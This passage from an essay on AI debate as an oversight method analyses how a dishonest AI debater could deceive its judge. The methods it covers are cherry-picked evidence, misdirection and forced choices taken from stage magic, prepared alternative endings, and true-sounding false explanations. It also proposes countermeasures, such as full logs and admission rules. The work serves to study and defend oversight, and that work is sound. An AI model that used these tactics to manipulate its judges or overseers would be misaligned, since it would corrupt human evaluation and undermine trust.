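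A debater might try to evade the check by saying that it tests the judge's intuition and not the claim. The judge can then ask the debater to forecast how often people with good intuition get the question wrong, and how often people with poor intuition do. If the question is a trap, the honest forecast is that nearly everyone in both groups gets it wrong.

The forecasts have to come before the result because people are bad at reconstructing what they would have expected. Munnich and Ranney describe an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which some people read the methods of six scientific studies and considered two possible results for each, while others read the actual result. For five of the six studies, the people who knew the result found it less surprising. In another experiment, by Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had been told a patient's diagnosis overestimated how likely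 they would have been to reach it themselves. Giving a reason for each alternative diagnosis reduced the error but did not remove it. A judge who considers what the other result would have meant only after seeing the actual one is likely to have the same trouble.

None of these experiments tested two-sided forecasts in a debate. A judge can use such forecasts without anyone's permission, but making them compulsory would require a debate rule.

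### A fair way to loosen misplaced confidence

An honest debater may have a good reason to bring up an unrelated case where the judge's intuition fails. If the judge is so sure of their intuition that they won't consider the evidence, the example might get them to look at it.

Some research on economic opinions supports this. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that people don't normally revise their beliefs more for economists than for the general public. They began to do so after the researchers exposed gaps in their knowledge, even gaps outside economics. The researchers told Waterloo News about people who gave more weight to economists after failing to explain how a helicopter takes off. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that trying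 to explain one thing also shows people how little they understand about unrelated things. According to PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion*, failing to explain how snow forms can make people doubt that they know how a zipper works, and Meyers had found no limit to the effect in three studies.

The people in these experiments became humbler and moved toward the views of the better-informed source, but they knew which opinions came from economists. A debate judge sees two capable systems contradict each other and isn't told which one is honest, so a humbled judge may become more receptive to whichever debater exposed the gap in the judge's knowledge. Meyers told PsyPost that the team had begun to study whether humbled people also listen to experts speaking outside their field, such as a doctor with views on economics. That would be useful to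 know here because a debater that has just explained the Monty Hall problem has likewise shown knowledge of one subject while arguing about another.

The breadth of the effect is also a little worrying. Nearly everybody overestimates how well they understand zippers, so you learn little about whether you are worse than other people when you find out that you do too. If you had assumed that you were an exception, or that people in general were better at this than they are, then your starting figure of 80 percent was still too high, and you should lower it. But you can learn this only once, and a judge who already knows that some puzzles fool almost everyone should not lower their confidence each time a debater produces another.

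So the defence holds if the question was a fair test of the intuition that the judge is relying on. Somebody other than the debater should choose it, or draw it at random, from questions that resemble the disputed one, and the judge must have had a real chance of getting it right. In the OpenAI debates about counterintuitive physics, for example, a judge who fails a problem drawn at random from a book of such problems learns something about how far to trust their intuition on the next. The judge's own record in similar debates, where the correct answers later became known, would be better still. Someone whose intuition had been wrong in eight of the last twenty would know how much to trust it in the twenty-first without needing a debater to pick a puzzle for them.

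## Genuine checks picked because they are unrepresentative

A dishonest debater can also mislead the judge with a check that is relevant to the dispute. Suppose it runs both van-loading programs on a real job from the delivery company's archive, and they agree. The job bears on the disputed claim and nobody has tampered with the result, so the opponent can't fault either. However, the judge doesn't know how the job was chosen. The result is strong evidence if the job was drawn at random, but may be worth almost nothing if the debater searched for one on which the programs agree.

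This happens in research too. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, cite an energy-saving programme that a company tested in 111 trials with local utilities across the US. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked unusually well, and its effect was smaller at later sites. The trials covered more than 8 million people, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias from choosing unrepresentative sites.

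### The best of many tries

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the programs agree on 90 percent of the jobs if the claim is true and 10 percent if it is false, and the judge starts at even odds. Somebody draws one job at random, and the programs agree on it. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so the judge should be 90 percent sure of the claim.

Now suppose the debater privately tried 20 random jobs and showed the judge one on which the programs agreed. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the debater was to find at least one such job. If the claim is true, the debater was practically certain to find one. If the claim is false, the programs would disagree on all 20 jobs with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the debater would still find a job on which they agreed about 88 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.88, or about 1.14, so the judge's belief should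 rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

In general, let *p* be the chance of a success on one random try if the claim is true, and *q* the chance if it is false. If the debater makes *n* tries and shows a success whenever it has one, then

likelihood ratio = (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

With a single try, this ratio is *p*/*q*. As the number of tries grows, the numerator and denominator both approach 1, and so does the ratio.

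| Jobs the debater tried | Likelihood ratio of one success | Belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.005 | 50% |

Showing several successes helps the judge only if they were picked from a fairly small pool of tries. Three successes picked from 20 tries have a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, which raises the judge's confidence to 76 percent. Three picked from 50 raise it only to 53 percent, the same as one picked from 20. Three random successes in a row would raise it to 99.9 percent.

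The original van example is even worse for the judge. The dishonest debater has already compared the programs on all 10,000 jobs, and they agree on 3,000 of them. It would have had a success to show whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is exactly 1. Insisting on a job that looks hard doesn't help the judge much. If 1,000 jobs look hard and the programs agree on only 20 of those, the debater can still show one of the 20.

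The judge should predict that the programs will agree on this job, simply because the debater picked it. The debater already knows the result and would hardly have offered a job that counts against its case. But the judge thinks about hard-looking jobs in general and predicts that the programs will disagree, which gives the debater the advantage of explaining a failed prediction. A judge who considers why the job was picked isn't surprised by the result, so the debater loses that advantage.

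### When the judge doesn't know the size of the pool

The judge usually won't know how many jobs the debater tried. In that case, they have to average the chance of a success over the pool sizes they think possible, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false, and then divide one average by the other.

Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the debater tried one job or 20. The average chance of a success is 95 percent if the claim is true and 49 percent if it is false. A success is therefore 1.9 times as likely if the claim is true, and the judge's belief in the claim should be 66 percent. That is lower than 72 percent, the midpoint between the 90 percent that one try would justify and the 53 percent that 20 would, because the success is itself evidence that the debater tried many jobs. It raises the chance of 20 tries from 50 to 65 percent. If the judge initially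 gives 20 tries only a 10 percent chance, their belief in the claim should be 84 percent.

A debater need not decide in advance how many jobs to try. It can keep going until one succeeds. If it never gives up, every search ends in a success, so the success alone is not evidence either way. The evidence is the number of tries, which the judge can't see because the debater shows only the successful job. A success on the first try has a ratio of 9. On the second try the ratio is 1, because the earlier failure cancels the success. On the third it is 1/9, so a judge who knew about the two failures should be 90 percent sure that the claim is *false*.

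Uncertainty about the pool also hurts an honest debater. If the debater draws one job at random and the programs agree, it has earned a ratio of 9, but a judge who assumes 20 tries will credit it with 1.14. Di Tillio and colleagues call this kind of situation a credibility crisis. A researcher's ability to manipulate the evidence harms both the researcher and the person evaluating it, and both would gain from strict procedures that made manipulation impossible.

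### When selection makes evidence better

Picking can also strengthen the evidence. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large pool with the same number of random results. It proves that the picked results can be either more or less informative than the random ones, depending on how results scatter around the truth.

Their model deals with checks that give a number. For example, the debaters might disagree about how many minutes a new loading method saves on the average job. If the savings on individual jobs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the saving on a random job is typically about 10 minutes away from the true average. A debater who shows the best of 20 jobs will exaggerate the saving by about 19 minutes on average. But the best of 20 varies less from one set of jobs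 to the next, with a standard deviation of only about 5 minutes. A judge who knows that the debater tried 20 jobs can therefore subtract 19 minutes and get a better estimate than a random job would have given.

This works because very high values are so rare in a normal distribution that the best of 20 nearly always lands in a narrow range. An exponential distribution has a much longer upper tail. If a single job has the same spread of 10 minutes, the best of 20 has a spread of nearly 13, so the judge would have been better off with a random job. In a 2018 working paper with the same title, Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for when a larger pool helps or hurts, for a single reported result. If *F* is the probability that the noise falls below a given level, a larger pool always helps when the logarithm of −log *F* is concave (curves downward) and always hurts when it curves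 upward. For the Gumbel distribution it is a straight line, so picking from a larger pool only adds a constant to the result, which the judge subtracts, leaving the judge no better or worse informed.

A selected check with a yes-or-no result can also be either more or less informative than a random one. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, imagine a professor who wants the head of department to interview a job candidate. The head has time to read one of the candidate's 50 papers, and the professor chooses which. In their first case, 5 percent of a strong candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 0.5 percent of a weak candidate's. The professor can find an excellent paper for 92 percent of strong candidates but only 22 percent of weak ones. If half the candidates are strong and the head interviews whenever the paper is excellent, the head decides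 correctly 85 percent of the time. With a random paper, the head would decide correctly only 52 percent of the time, because most papers by either kind of candidate aren't excellent.

In the second case, 95 percent of a strong candidate's papers are excellent, compared with 5 percent of a weak candidate's. If the head read a random paper, the head would make the right decision 95 percent of the time. But the professor can find an excellent paper for practically every strong candidate and for 92 percent of the weak ones, so the head's success rate falls to 54 percent when the professor chooses the paper.

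The van dispute resembles the second case. Even if the claim is false, the archive holds thousands of jobs on which the programs agree. Letting a debater choose the check helps the judge only when successful checks are so rare that a debater with a false claim would probably find none in the whole pool.

All of this assumes that the judge knows the size of the pool. In the loading method example, a judge who mistakes the best of 20 jobs for a random one will overestimate the saving by about 19 minutes. A judge who suspects selection but doesn't know the size of the pool can't tell how much to subtract. The right amount is zero for a single random job, 19 minutes for the best of 20 and 32 minutes for the best of 1,000. If the judge thinks that 20 and 1,000 tries are equally likely, the typical error of the best estimate is about 8 minutes, slightly less than with a random job. If one try and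 1,000 are equally likely, the typical error is about 18 minutes, and the judge would learn more from a random job.

Di Tillio and colleagues reach similar conclusions in the working paper. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about the size of the pool leaves the evaluator worse off. With normal noise and an even chance of one try or two, the evaluator often does better than with a random result, unless they were already strongly inclined to accept. Uncertainty can also make a spectacular result less convincing than a good one, because the spectacular result suggests a larger pool. A debater might then hold back its best result and show a more believable one.

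They also find that an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can sometimes gain from it, if the noise is normally distributed and the evaluator demands very strong evidence before accepting a claim. Even the best of several results will rarely meet such a high standard if the claim is false, but selection lets some true claims pass that would have narrowly missed it. A debate judge shouldn't count on this, because how high the standard has to be depends on the size of the pool, which the dishonest debater chooses.

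### How people respond to selected evidence

To correct for selection, a judge has to think about results they never saw. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how well 414 students at Columbia and New York University do this. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls carried the letter A, compared with 10 percent in the yellow urn. A sender saw which urn was chosen and some balls from it. Depending on the session, the sender had between one and 50 balls to choose from and could show a receiver up to one or up to three of them, but couldn't alter them. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had and how many the sender could show, and then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more the higher the receiver's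 answer.

When the sender's only ball was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a random A. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers still put the chance at 64 percent. If every sender showed the best ball available, the correct estimate would be barely above 50 percent, because a sender with 50 balls from the yellow urn has an A to show 99.5 percent of the time.

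Some senders did not show the best ball, so some of the receivers' extra confidence was justified. Farina and colleagues therefore also worked out what receivers should have believed given how senders actually behaved. When the pool grew from one ball to 50, receivers should have lowered their answer for a ball with the same letter by 26 points, but they lowered it by 17.

Among senders who could show three balls out of 50, 17 percent seemed unwilling to deceive. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They earned about 51 points a round, while those who always showed their best earned 65. Training an AI debater to win would discourage this restraint, so a debate judge can expect less of it.

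Seeing more balls helped receivers when the pool was small. With a pool of ten, the correlation between their answers and the true colour was 0.62 if the sender could show three balls and 0.26 if the sender could show one. With a pool of 50, three balls gave a correlation of 0.15, no better than the 0.23 for one.

Unlike a debate judge, the receivers knew the size of the pool, and after every round they saw all the balls the sender could have chosen from. The figures come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, so the receivers had already practiced for 15. A judge who sees one demonstration from a pool of unknown size will probably correct less for selection.

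Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a working paper also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, studied who gains from selection. Two bins each held 50 balls, all red or all blue with equal probability. Each red ball was worth one point and each blue ball nothing. One player, the persuader, chose a bin, and both players saw its colour. The other player then took either both bins or a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader earned money only if the other player took the bins.

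In the second half of each session, the persuader secretly saw the colour of one bin before choosing which bin to show. The obvious trick is to show that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue, and persuaders did this 84 percent of the time. If they always do it, the other player sees red three times in four instead of half the time, and when that player sees red, the two bins together are worth 67 points on average instead of 75.

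A player who would have to give up 70 points should therefore take the bins after a random red and refuse after a picked one. But players took them 51 percent of the time after a random red and 46 percent after a picked one. The difference was larger when the partner was a computer that always used the trick, with 65 percent taking the bins after a random red and 46 percent after a picked one. Some players with human partners may have doubted that their partner would use it.

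If the other players had been perfectly rational, the chance to select would have hurt the persuaders when the fixed sum was 10 or 70. At 70, a red bin would no longer have persuaded anyone. At 10, players would have taken the bins after seeing a random bin of either colour, but they would now have refused after seeing blue, because a persuader who uses the trick shows blue only if both bins are blue. Instead, the estimated rate at which others took the bins rose from 59 to 65 percent when the sum was 40 and from 29 to 34 percent when it was 70, and stayed at about 76 percent when it was 10. Degan and colleagues conclude that the persuader always benefits, but on these figures it is more accurate to say that the persuader never lost. The abstract of the published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), makes only the weaker claim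 that theory predicted a loss in some instances and none occurred. The experiment was small, with 18 pairs of players and 18 more players who faced the computer.

The players who had to decide did slightly better with selection when the fixed sum was 10 or 40, and slightly worse when it was 70. They could gain because a blue bin had become nearly conclusive. In a debate, a judge who starts out doubting a claim is like the player with 70 points to lose, because that judge needs strong evidence to be persuaded and selection makes weak evidence look strong.

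People may fail to correct for selection because they don't think of the missing results. Enke gave two groups of participants the same information, but one group saw all of it on the screen, while the other had to infer part of it from what the screen did not show. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), he reports that a substantial fraction of the second group simply averaged the information they saw. For many of them, the missing information apparently didn't come to mind, and this happened more often when the problem required more complicated calculations. In a 2017 draft, Enke notes that some participants corrected fully for what they hadn't seen, while many gave exactly the answer they would have reached by ignoring it.

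Farina and colleagues can explain their results in a similar way, by assuming that some receivers understand selection and the rest take the evidence at face value. If that's right, an average answer of 64 percent doesn't mean that a typical receiver partially corrects for selection. The result of a debate with a single judge would then depend heavily on which kind of judge it has.

### Whether anyone can detect selection afterwards

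Farina and colleagues note that proving selection takes either direct evidence of what the sender intended or enough repeated reports to show a pattern. A judge who suspects selection but has seen only one successful van job has neither.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have led an AI model to a different decision. In one of their examples, a model rejects Alice's loan application, and the lender, Bob, tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. This is true, but Bob doesn't tell her that she would also have been accepted if she had been a man.

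Bob had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so anyone who finds the hidden one can show that he broke his own rule. But he could have looked at all the explanations before announcing a rule. Hinns and colleagues work through a case with five possible explanations. The one that changes the fewest facts involves the applicant's gender, while the one with the smallest overall change on a standard numerical scale doesn't. Choosing the best explanation by either measure is reasonable, so a lender with something to hide can pick whichever measure gives the more convenient answer.

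In another test, on a widely used dataset, the provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with full access to the stated procedure would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Eight of the first 100 explanations broke the stated rule. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42 percent of the time.

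A debater can justify its choice of van job in the same way, by saying that it picked the job with the most parcels, the heaviest load, the most vans or the latest date. If the programs agree on 30 percent of jobs, each rule has roughly a 30 percent chance of leading to a job on which they agree. With ten unrelated rules, the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent. This is the best-of-many calculation again, with rules in place of jobs. A sensible-sounding reason for picking a job is therefore weak evidence that the debater picked it fairly, unless the debater gave the reason before it knew the result.

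Even with proof that a debater picked the job, the judge can't tell which debater is lying, because an honest debater also wants to win and may well search the 9,600 jobs on which the programs agree for the one that will impress the judge most. The judge should ignore the success, but shouldn't conclude that the claim is false.

Cherry-picking is much easier to prove than to rule out. Hinns and colleagues point out that finding one better explanation than the one presented is enough to prove it, but showing that no better one exists can mean checking every alternative.

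### When one hand-picked case is decisive

The same asymmetry creates an exception to everything above. A single job on which the programs disagree refutes the claim that they agree on *every* job, no matter how the opponent found it. If the claim were true, the chance of finding such a job in the formula for the best of many tries would be zero, however long the search.

The judge should therefore want the opponent to search as hard as it can. If the programs disagree on one job in 1,000, an opponent that tries 1,000 random jobs has about a 37 percent chance of finding no disagreement. If it tries 5,000, the chance falls below 1 percent. If an opponent that is trying to win searches that hard and finds no disagreement, that is good evidence for the claim.

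One hand-picked job is also enough to prove that the programs agree on *at least one* job. But a single job can't settle a claim about most jobs. If the programs agree on 9,600 jobs, a dishonest opponent can still show the judge one of the 400 on which they disagree. To refute the claim outright, the opponent would have to show disagreements on half the archive, which would take the judge about seven months to verify at an hour per job.

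Debaters therefore have a reason to blur the difference between "most" and "all". The debater defending the fast program might first say that it works on these jobs, then claim after the first counterexample to have meant most of them. An opponent might attack a careful claim about most jobs as if it were about all of them. The judge should have the debaters settle the exact wording before anyone runs a check, because the wording determines whether a single job can refute the claim.

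The check must also be reliable for a counterexample to be decisive. Suppose the fast program is always right, but the test setup garbles one result in 100 at random. An opponent that tries 100 jobs then has a 63 percent chance of finding an apparent failure. Rerunning the job would usually expose the error. But if the error always affects the same job, a rerun won't help, and the judge will have to find out what the script did.

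## Misdirection borrowed from stage magic

When the dishonest debater's script passes off the exact program's answer as the fast program's, nothing on the judge's screen looks wrong. Magicians also have to show people a result without letting them work out what produced it. Psychologists have tested some of the magicians' methods, so magic is a good place to look for tricks that a judge should be able to recognise.

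### Perception, memory and reasoning

*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti et al., 2014) defines misdirection as manipulating a spectator away from the cause of a magic effect. This is broader than the definition some magicians use, which covers only diverting attention. A spectator can see the crucial move and still not understand the trick. To work it out, they have to notice the move, remember it, and connect it to the result. A magician can interfere with any of these steps, so the taxonomy sorts misdirection by whether it works on perception, memory or reasoning.

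The magician Blackstone misdirected the audience's perception by having a technician chase an escaped duck while somebody else removed the remaining ducks from their box. A magician can misdirect memory by recapping the trick wrongly, for instance by saying that the spectator shuffled the cards when the magician actually shuffled them. To misdirect reasoning, a magician might take a scarf out of a pocket to leave something else in it. The audience sees the hand go into the pocket but thinks it went in to get the scarf.

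A debater can do all of this in text. For example, it can give the judge a false recap, such as "You picked the job and watched both programs run," when the debater supplied the shortlist and the judge saw only the outputs.

*Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, a critical reply, calls the taxonomy merely another way of arranging fuzzy concepts and notes that a single trick can have hundreds of methods. A judge therefore can't use the taxonomy as a checklist, but it is still a useful reminder that watching closely is not enough to catch a trick.

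### Watching the result and missing the set-up

A dishonest debater wants the judge to focus on a demonstration's result, and asking the judge to predict that result helps. Kuhn and colleagues describe a magician who announces that a coin will vanish on the third tap of a wand. While everybody watches the coin, the wand vanishes. A judge who has just predicted that two outputs will differ will likewise watch the outputs instead of the script that prints them.

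People also pay less attention before a trick seems to have started. According to Kuhn and colleagues, doing the secret work then is one of the most powerful techniques. For example, a magician gets rid of a lighter before pretending to eat it. In a debate, the equivalent period is before the judge makes a prediction, when someone writes the script, picks the job, and sets the time limit for the exact program.

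Audiences rule out some explanations of a magic trick because they can't believe anyone would go to so much trouble. The dishonest debater in the van example has used about 10,000 hours of computing to compare the programs on every job, and it may use all of that work to pick one job for one demonstration. A judge who assumes nobody would bother underestimates what a debater will do to win.

Attention drops again just after the climax. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the Cups and Balls routine, in which a magician who has just made a ball appear can reach into a pocket with less risk of being seen. A debater could use the moment after a failed prediction to quietly replace the claim "the programs agree on this job" with the broader claim "the programs agree on jobs like this".

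### Choices that feel free

A judge who suspects that the debater picked the job may ask to choose one instead. Magicians handle similar suspicion by *forcing*, which means controlling a choice that the spectator believes is free. Kuhn and colleagues leave forcing out of their taxonomy, but it matters in debate because a judge who has chosen the job will infer that nobody picked it for its result.

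In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a professional magician approached people on university campuses and on the streets of Vancouver. He flipped through a deck in about half a second and asked each person to choose a card by glancing at one. He showed one card for longer than the others, and it was probably the only one they could see clearly. Of 105 people, 98 percent chose it, and 91 percent of those said they had chosen freely. When the magician asked why they had picked it, several said it had a bright colour, even when it was black. Some participants felt nervous and may have gone along with what they thought he wanted, but the results barely changed when he acted more casually.

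Subtler influences work less often. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, laid four cards face down in a row and asked 200 people to push one forward. About 52 percent pushed the third from their left, which is easy to reach with the right hand, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. They felt as free in their choice as those who pushed another card. In the second of two experiments, 60 percent took the target card when told to push a card, but only 36 percent did when told to choose a card and then push it. A judge who stops to think about the choice may therefore be harder to steer.

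Bownds (2020) quotes a study in which a performer used subtle cues to suggest the three of diamonds. Eighteen percent of participants chose that card, compared with none of the 23 people who watched a version without the cues. The cues worked as well on video as in person.

Magicians also have a method that never fails, which they call equivoque or the magician's choice. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician's Choice*, tested it with four cards on a table, where the experimenter wanted the participant to end up with the third:

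1. The experimenter asks the participant to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, she takes the other two away. If not, she takes away the two that the participant touched.
2. She asks the participant to touch one of the two remaining cards. If it is the third card, she removes the other one. If not, she removes the one that the participant touched.
3. She pushes the last card forward and says that it is the participant's card.

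The trick works because the magician never says beforehand what touching a card will mean. In the first experiment, 97 people rated how free they had felt at 80 out of 100 on average, which was reasonable because they could touch whichever cards they liked. But they also rated their influence on the final card at 53, although they had none. In the second experiment, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row and ended up with the card in the same position every time. They felt somewhat less free by the end, but their sense of influence did not fall significantly. Nobody in either experiment worked out the method.

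A debater could misdirect with words alone. *Would you be impressed*, an article on applying magic to chatbot conversations, gives the example of a magician who asks which colour is "safe", red or black, and keeps the red cards in play whatever the spectator answers. If the spectator says red, the magician takes "safe" to mean safe from the discard pile. If the spectator says black, the magician takes it to mean safe from being picked.

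Suppose the debater lists four hard-looking van jobs, and the programs agree on only one of them. The debater asks the judge to "single out" two, then one, and steers the judge to the job it wants. A judge who thinks the job was picked at random will raise the probability that the claim is true from 20 to 44 percent, as in the earlier calculation. But the judge should have stayed at 20 percent, because the debater could have arranged the same result whether the claim was true or false.

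### Several prepared endings

Many techniques for forcing a choice sometimes fail, so magicians keep a backup. In the stage routine described in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose*, the magician tried to force a card and, if that failed, used sleight of hand to produce the card the spectator had actually chosen. None of the spectators noticed.

Magicians call prepared alternatives *multiple outs*. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the spectator names a number from one to four, and the magician takes a matching prediction out of an envelope that holds one for every number. The trick works because most people assume it has one fixed ending. If the envelope held only one prediction, it would match by luck one time in four, so a match would favour real foresight over luck by a likelihood ratio of 4. Because it holds all four, a match is certain with or without foresight, and the ratio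 is 1.

A debater has multiple outs whenever it can see the result before saying what the result means. If the two programs agree on a job that looks hard, it says the shortcut handles even the worst cases. If they disagree, it says there are always a few exceptions and the judge's intuition is drawn to them. Either explanation sounds reasonable by itself, and the judge hears only one.

The debater can also collect more predictions than it needs. It might ask the judge to predict whether the programs will agree, how many vans will be full, how much weight will be left over, how long the fast program will take, and which parcel it will load last. If the judge has an 80 percent chance of being right about each, and the answers are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one prediction will be wrong (1 − 0.8⁵). The debater then builds its demonstration around that error and doesn't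 mention the other predictions. Requiring debaters to commit to their conclusion before the check runs would prevent this.

### A false explanation for a real result

A debater can also leave the result unaltered and lie about its cause. The closest experiment, *Fake science* (Lan, Mohr and colleagues, 2018), tested whether a magic trick could make people believe in a psychological skill that the performer hadn't used.

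The participants were 90 psychology undergraduates in a lecture theatre at Tsinghua University in China. The performer, an amateur magician, asked their lecturer to hide a coin in one hand without letting him see. He then said which hand it was in, and claimed to know from suggestion, psychology, tiny facial expressions and muscle movements. He was right all four times, but he actually used a conjuring device to locate the coin.

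Before and after the performance, students rated 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered whether each of five principles, such as reading facial expressions, was real, whether the performer used it to succeed, and whether it would work in other situations. Belief that the performer had used the principles rose a lot (d = 0.86), and belief that they work elsewhere rose less (d = 0.38). Belief in the principles themselves hardly changed (d = 0.08, which could easily be chance).

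The students were right to reject luck, because a guesser would find the coin four times in a row only about 6 percent of the time. But a skilled mind reader and a magician with a hidden device would both find it every time, so the students couldn't tell from the four successes which of the two they were watching. On average, they rated psychological skill, which was the performer's own explanation, as more likely than trickery.

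Lan and colleagues had also told half the students in writing that the performer belonged to a magic association, and the other half that he belonged to a psychology association. This made no difference to how the students explained the performance or what they believed afterwards. However, the lecturer had already told everybody that the experiment was about "mental magic", which weakens the comparison. Lan and colleagues concede that the labels may have been too subtle and that the university setting may have made the performer more credible. No group answered the questions twice without seeing the trick, so some of the increase may have come from repeating the questions or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

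The pattern of results is worrying for debate because the most convincing false explanation may use a true principle. For example, a job with many small parcels really can have a huge number of possible arrangements. But suppose the fast program answered correctly only because someone had stored the answer to that job. The principle would still be true, but it would not explain the result. A judge who accepts the explanation will also expect the fast program to succeed on other jobs with small parcels.

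Magicians sometimes plant a false explanation to disprove it. In the Egg Bag trick, the magician pretends to sneak an egg under one arm, so the audience pays little attention to the bag, where the egg sits in a secret compartment. A debater can similarly raise a weak objection to its own check, such as that a clock was set wrong, and refute it at length. The judge may then feel that the check has survived scrutiny.

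### Staged psychic events

Researchers have found similar effects with explanations that are much harder to believe. In *Magic Performances*, Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) staged three shows for 49, 89 and 123 psychology students in London. The first used cards and locks and did not impress the students much. In the other two, a performer pretended to contact a dead relative of a woman in the audience who was secretly working with the researchers. He also guessed colours on a die, deliberately getting two out of five wrong to seem more genuine. In the second show, he gave the dead man's name as Zack instead of Jack. Psychic explanations were more common after these two shows than after the first. A dishonest debater might also try to seem genuine by conceding a small point or showing a minor failure.

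In *Talking to the dead in the classroom*, Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues repeated the séance with 419 students in Switzerland. About 65 percent of those in the analysis gave a psychic explanation, and 9 percent said it was a conjuring trick. Yet their average score on a questionnaire about general paranormal beliefs was 2.85 out of 7 both before and after the séance. Only their scores on the questions about spirits and contacting the dead rose, from 3.31 to 3.60. This study also had no comparison group.

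The earlier studies, including the 2018 shows and the single magic trick in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, likewise found no change in general paranormal beliefs. This shouldn't reassure a judge much, because the beliefs that did change were the ones closest to what people had just seen, and a claim in a debate is usually that kind of belief. A judge can be wrong about one program without changing their view of computing in general.

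The performer's label made a difference in the single-trick experiment, where students who believed they were watching a psychic gave more psychic explanations. It made no clear difference in the three 2018 shows, even though one group had read that the performer was a professional magician. Just knowing that somebody may be deceiving them therefore seems to give people little protection against a strong performance, though this conclusion doesn't cover warnings that explain how a trick works.

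### What changes in a debate

A magician's audience sees the trick once, in real time, with nobody there to contradict the performer. A debate can be logged in full, the opponent understands the subject, and the judge may be an AI model. These differences weaken some misdirection techniques much more than others.

The log does the most to expose a hidden set-up. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that misdirection is less effective when a trick is repeated. A log helps a judge more than a second viewing would, because the judge can stop at any line and search for the place where the script calls the exact program. But the log has to include the preparation, where most of the deception may have taken place, so it must start before the judge makes a prediction.

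A judge can also catch a false recap by checking the written record, but a judge who remembers the debate wrongly won't feel any need to check. In a third experiment by Pailhès and colleagues, the experimenter told 44 people that they would end up with Paris from a list of four holiday destinations, and then had them touch some of the others anyway. When she revealed a written prediction that they would choose Paris, 11 of them had forgotten what she had told them and were very surprised.

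Steered choices and prepared endings can go unnoticed even in a replay, because a recording shows only what happened. The judge can watch the debater keep the two jobs that the judge singled out, but can't see that it would have discarded them if they had been the wrong ones. This may be part of why people who went through equivoque three times still didn't work it out. Unlike a magician, an AI debater is a program, so whoever runs the debate may be able to restart it from a saved point and change the judge's choice. If the judge ends up with the same job whatever they single out, the choice wasn't free. Restarting the debater and giving it the opposite result can also expose a prepared ending, if it claims victory again. Either test could fail if the debater recognises it and behaves differently.

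The opponent can help the judge even without a restart. If it has compared the programs on every job, it can tell the judge that they disagree on the other three jobs in the list, and the judge may have time to verify one or two of those disagreements. The opponent can also point out that the debater never said what a disagreement would mean.

A false explanation is the hardest of the four to expose, because the log may contain a genuine result and no sign of tampering. If the fast program had stored the answer, the opponent would have to know where to look for it or suggest another check whose result would depend on which explanation was true. A new job with many small parcels would work, because the program can't have stored the answer to that job.

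Some of a magician's methods won't work on an AI judge that only reads text. It won't turn to watch an escaped duck or take the card nearest its right hand. But it might have its own habits when choosing from a list, and a debater trained against it would be rewarded for finding them. Ambiguous questions, false recaps, conclusions fitted to the result and false explanations all consist of words, so they could in principle work on a model too, though the experiments on people can't show how often. A debater in training could also try thousands of wordings on the same judge and keep whichever worked best, while a magician gets far less practice with any one spectator.

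## Rules on which checks may be run and who chooses them

Most of the tricks described so far work because the debater controls the check, from picking the job and writing the script to deciding afterwards what the result means. Whoever runs the debate can limit that control with an *admission rule*, which sets who may choose a check and what conditions it must meet before the judge sees it. Economists have studied who should choose, using games in which one player tries to persuade another but can prove only part of what they say.

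### One check and a debater who may bluff

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a game between a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows the facts and wants the listener to say yes regardless. The listener wants to say yes only if the facts justify it, but can verify only one of them. For example, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if their average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer.

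Suppose an applicant's score in each of two jobs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer should hire if the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who always asks about the first job, and hires if that score is at least 1/2, is wrong a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job to ask about and the employer requires a score of at least 2/3, the employer is wrong only a sixth of the time. Letting an interested party choose the evidence can therefore help, as long as the listener raises the standard to account for that choice.

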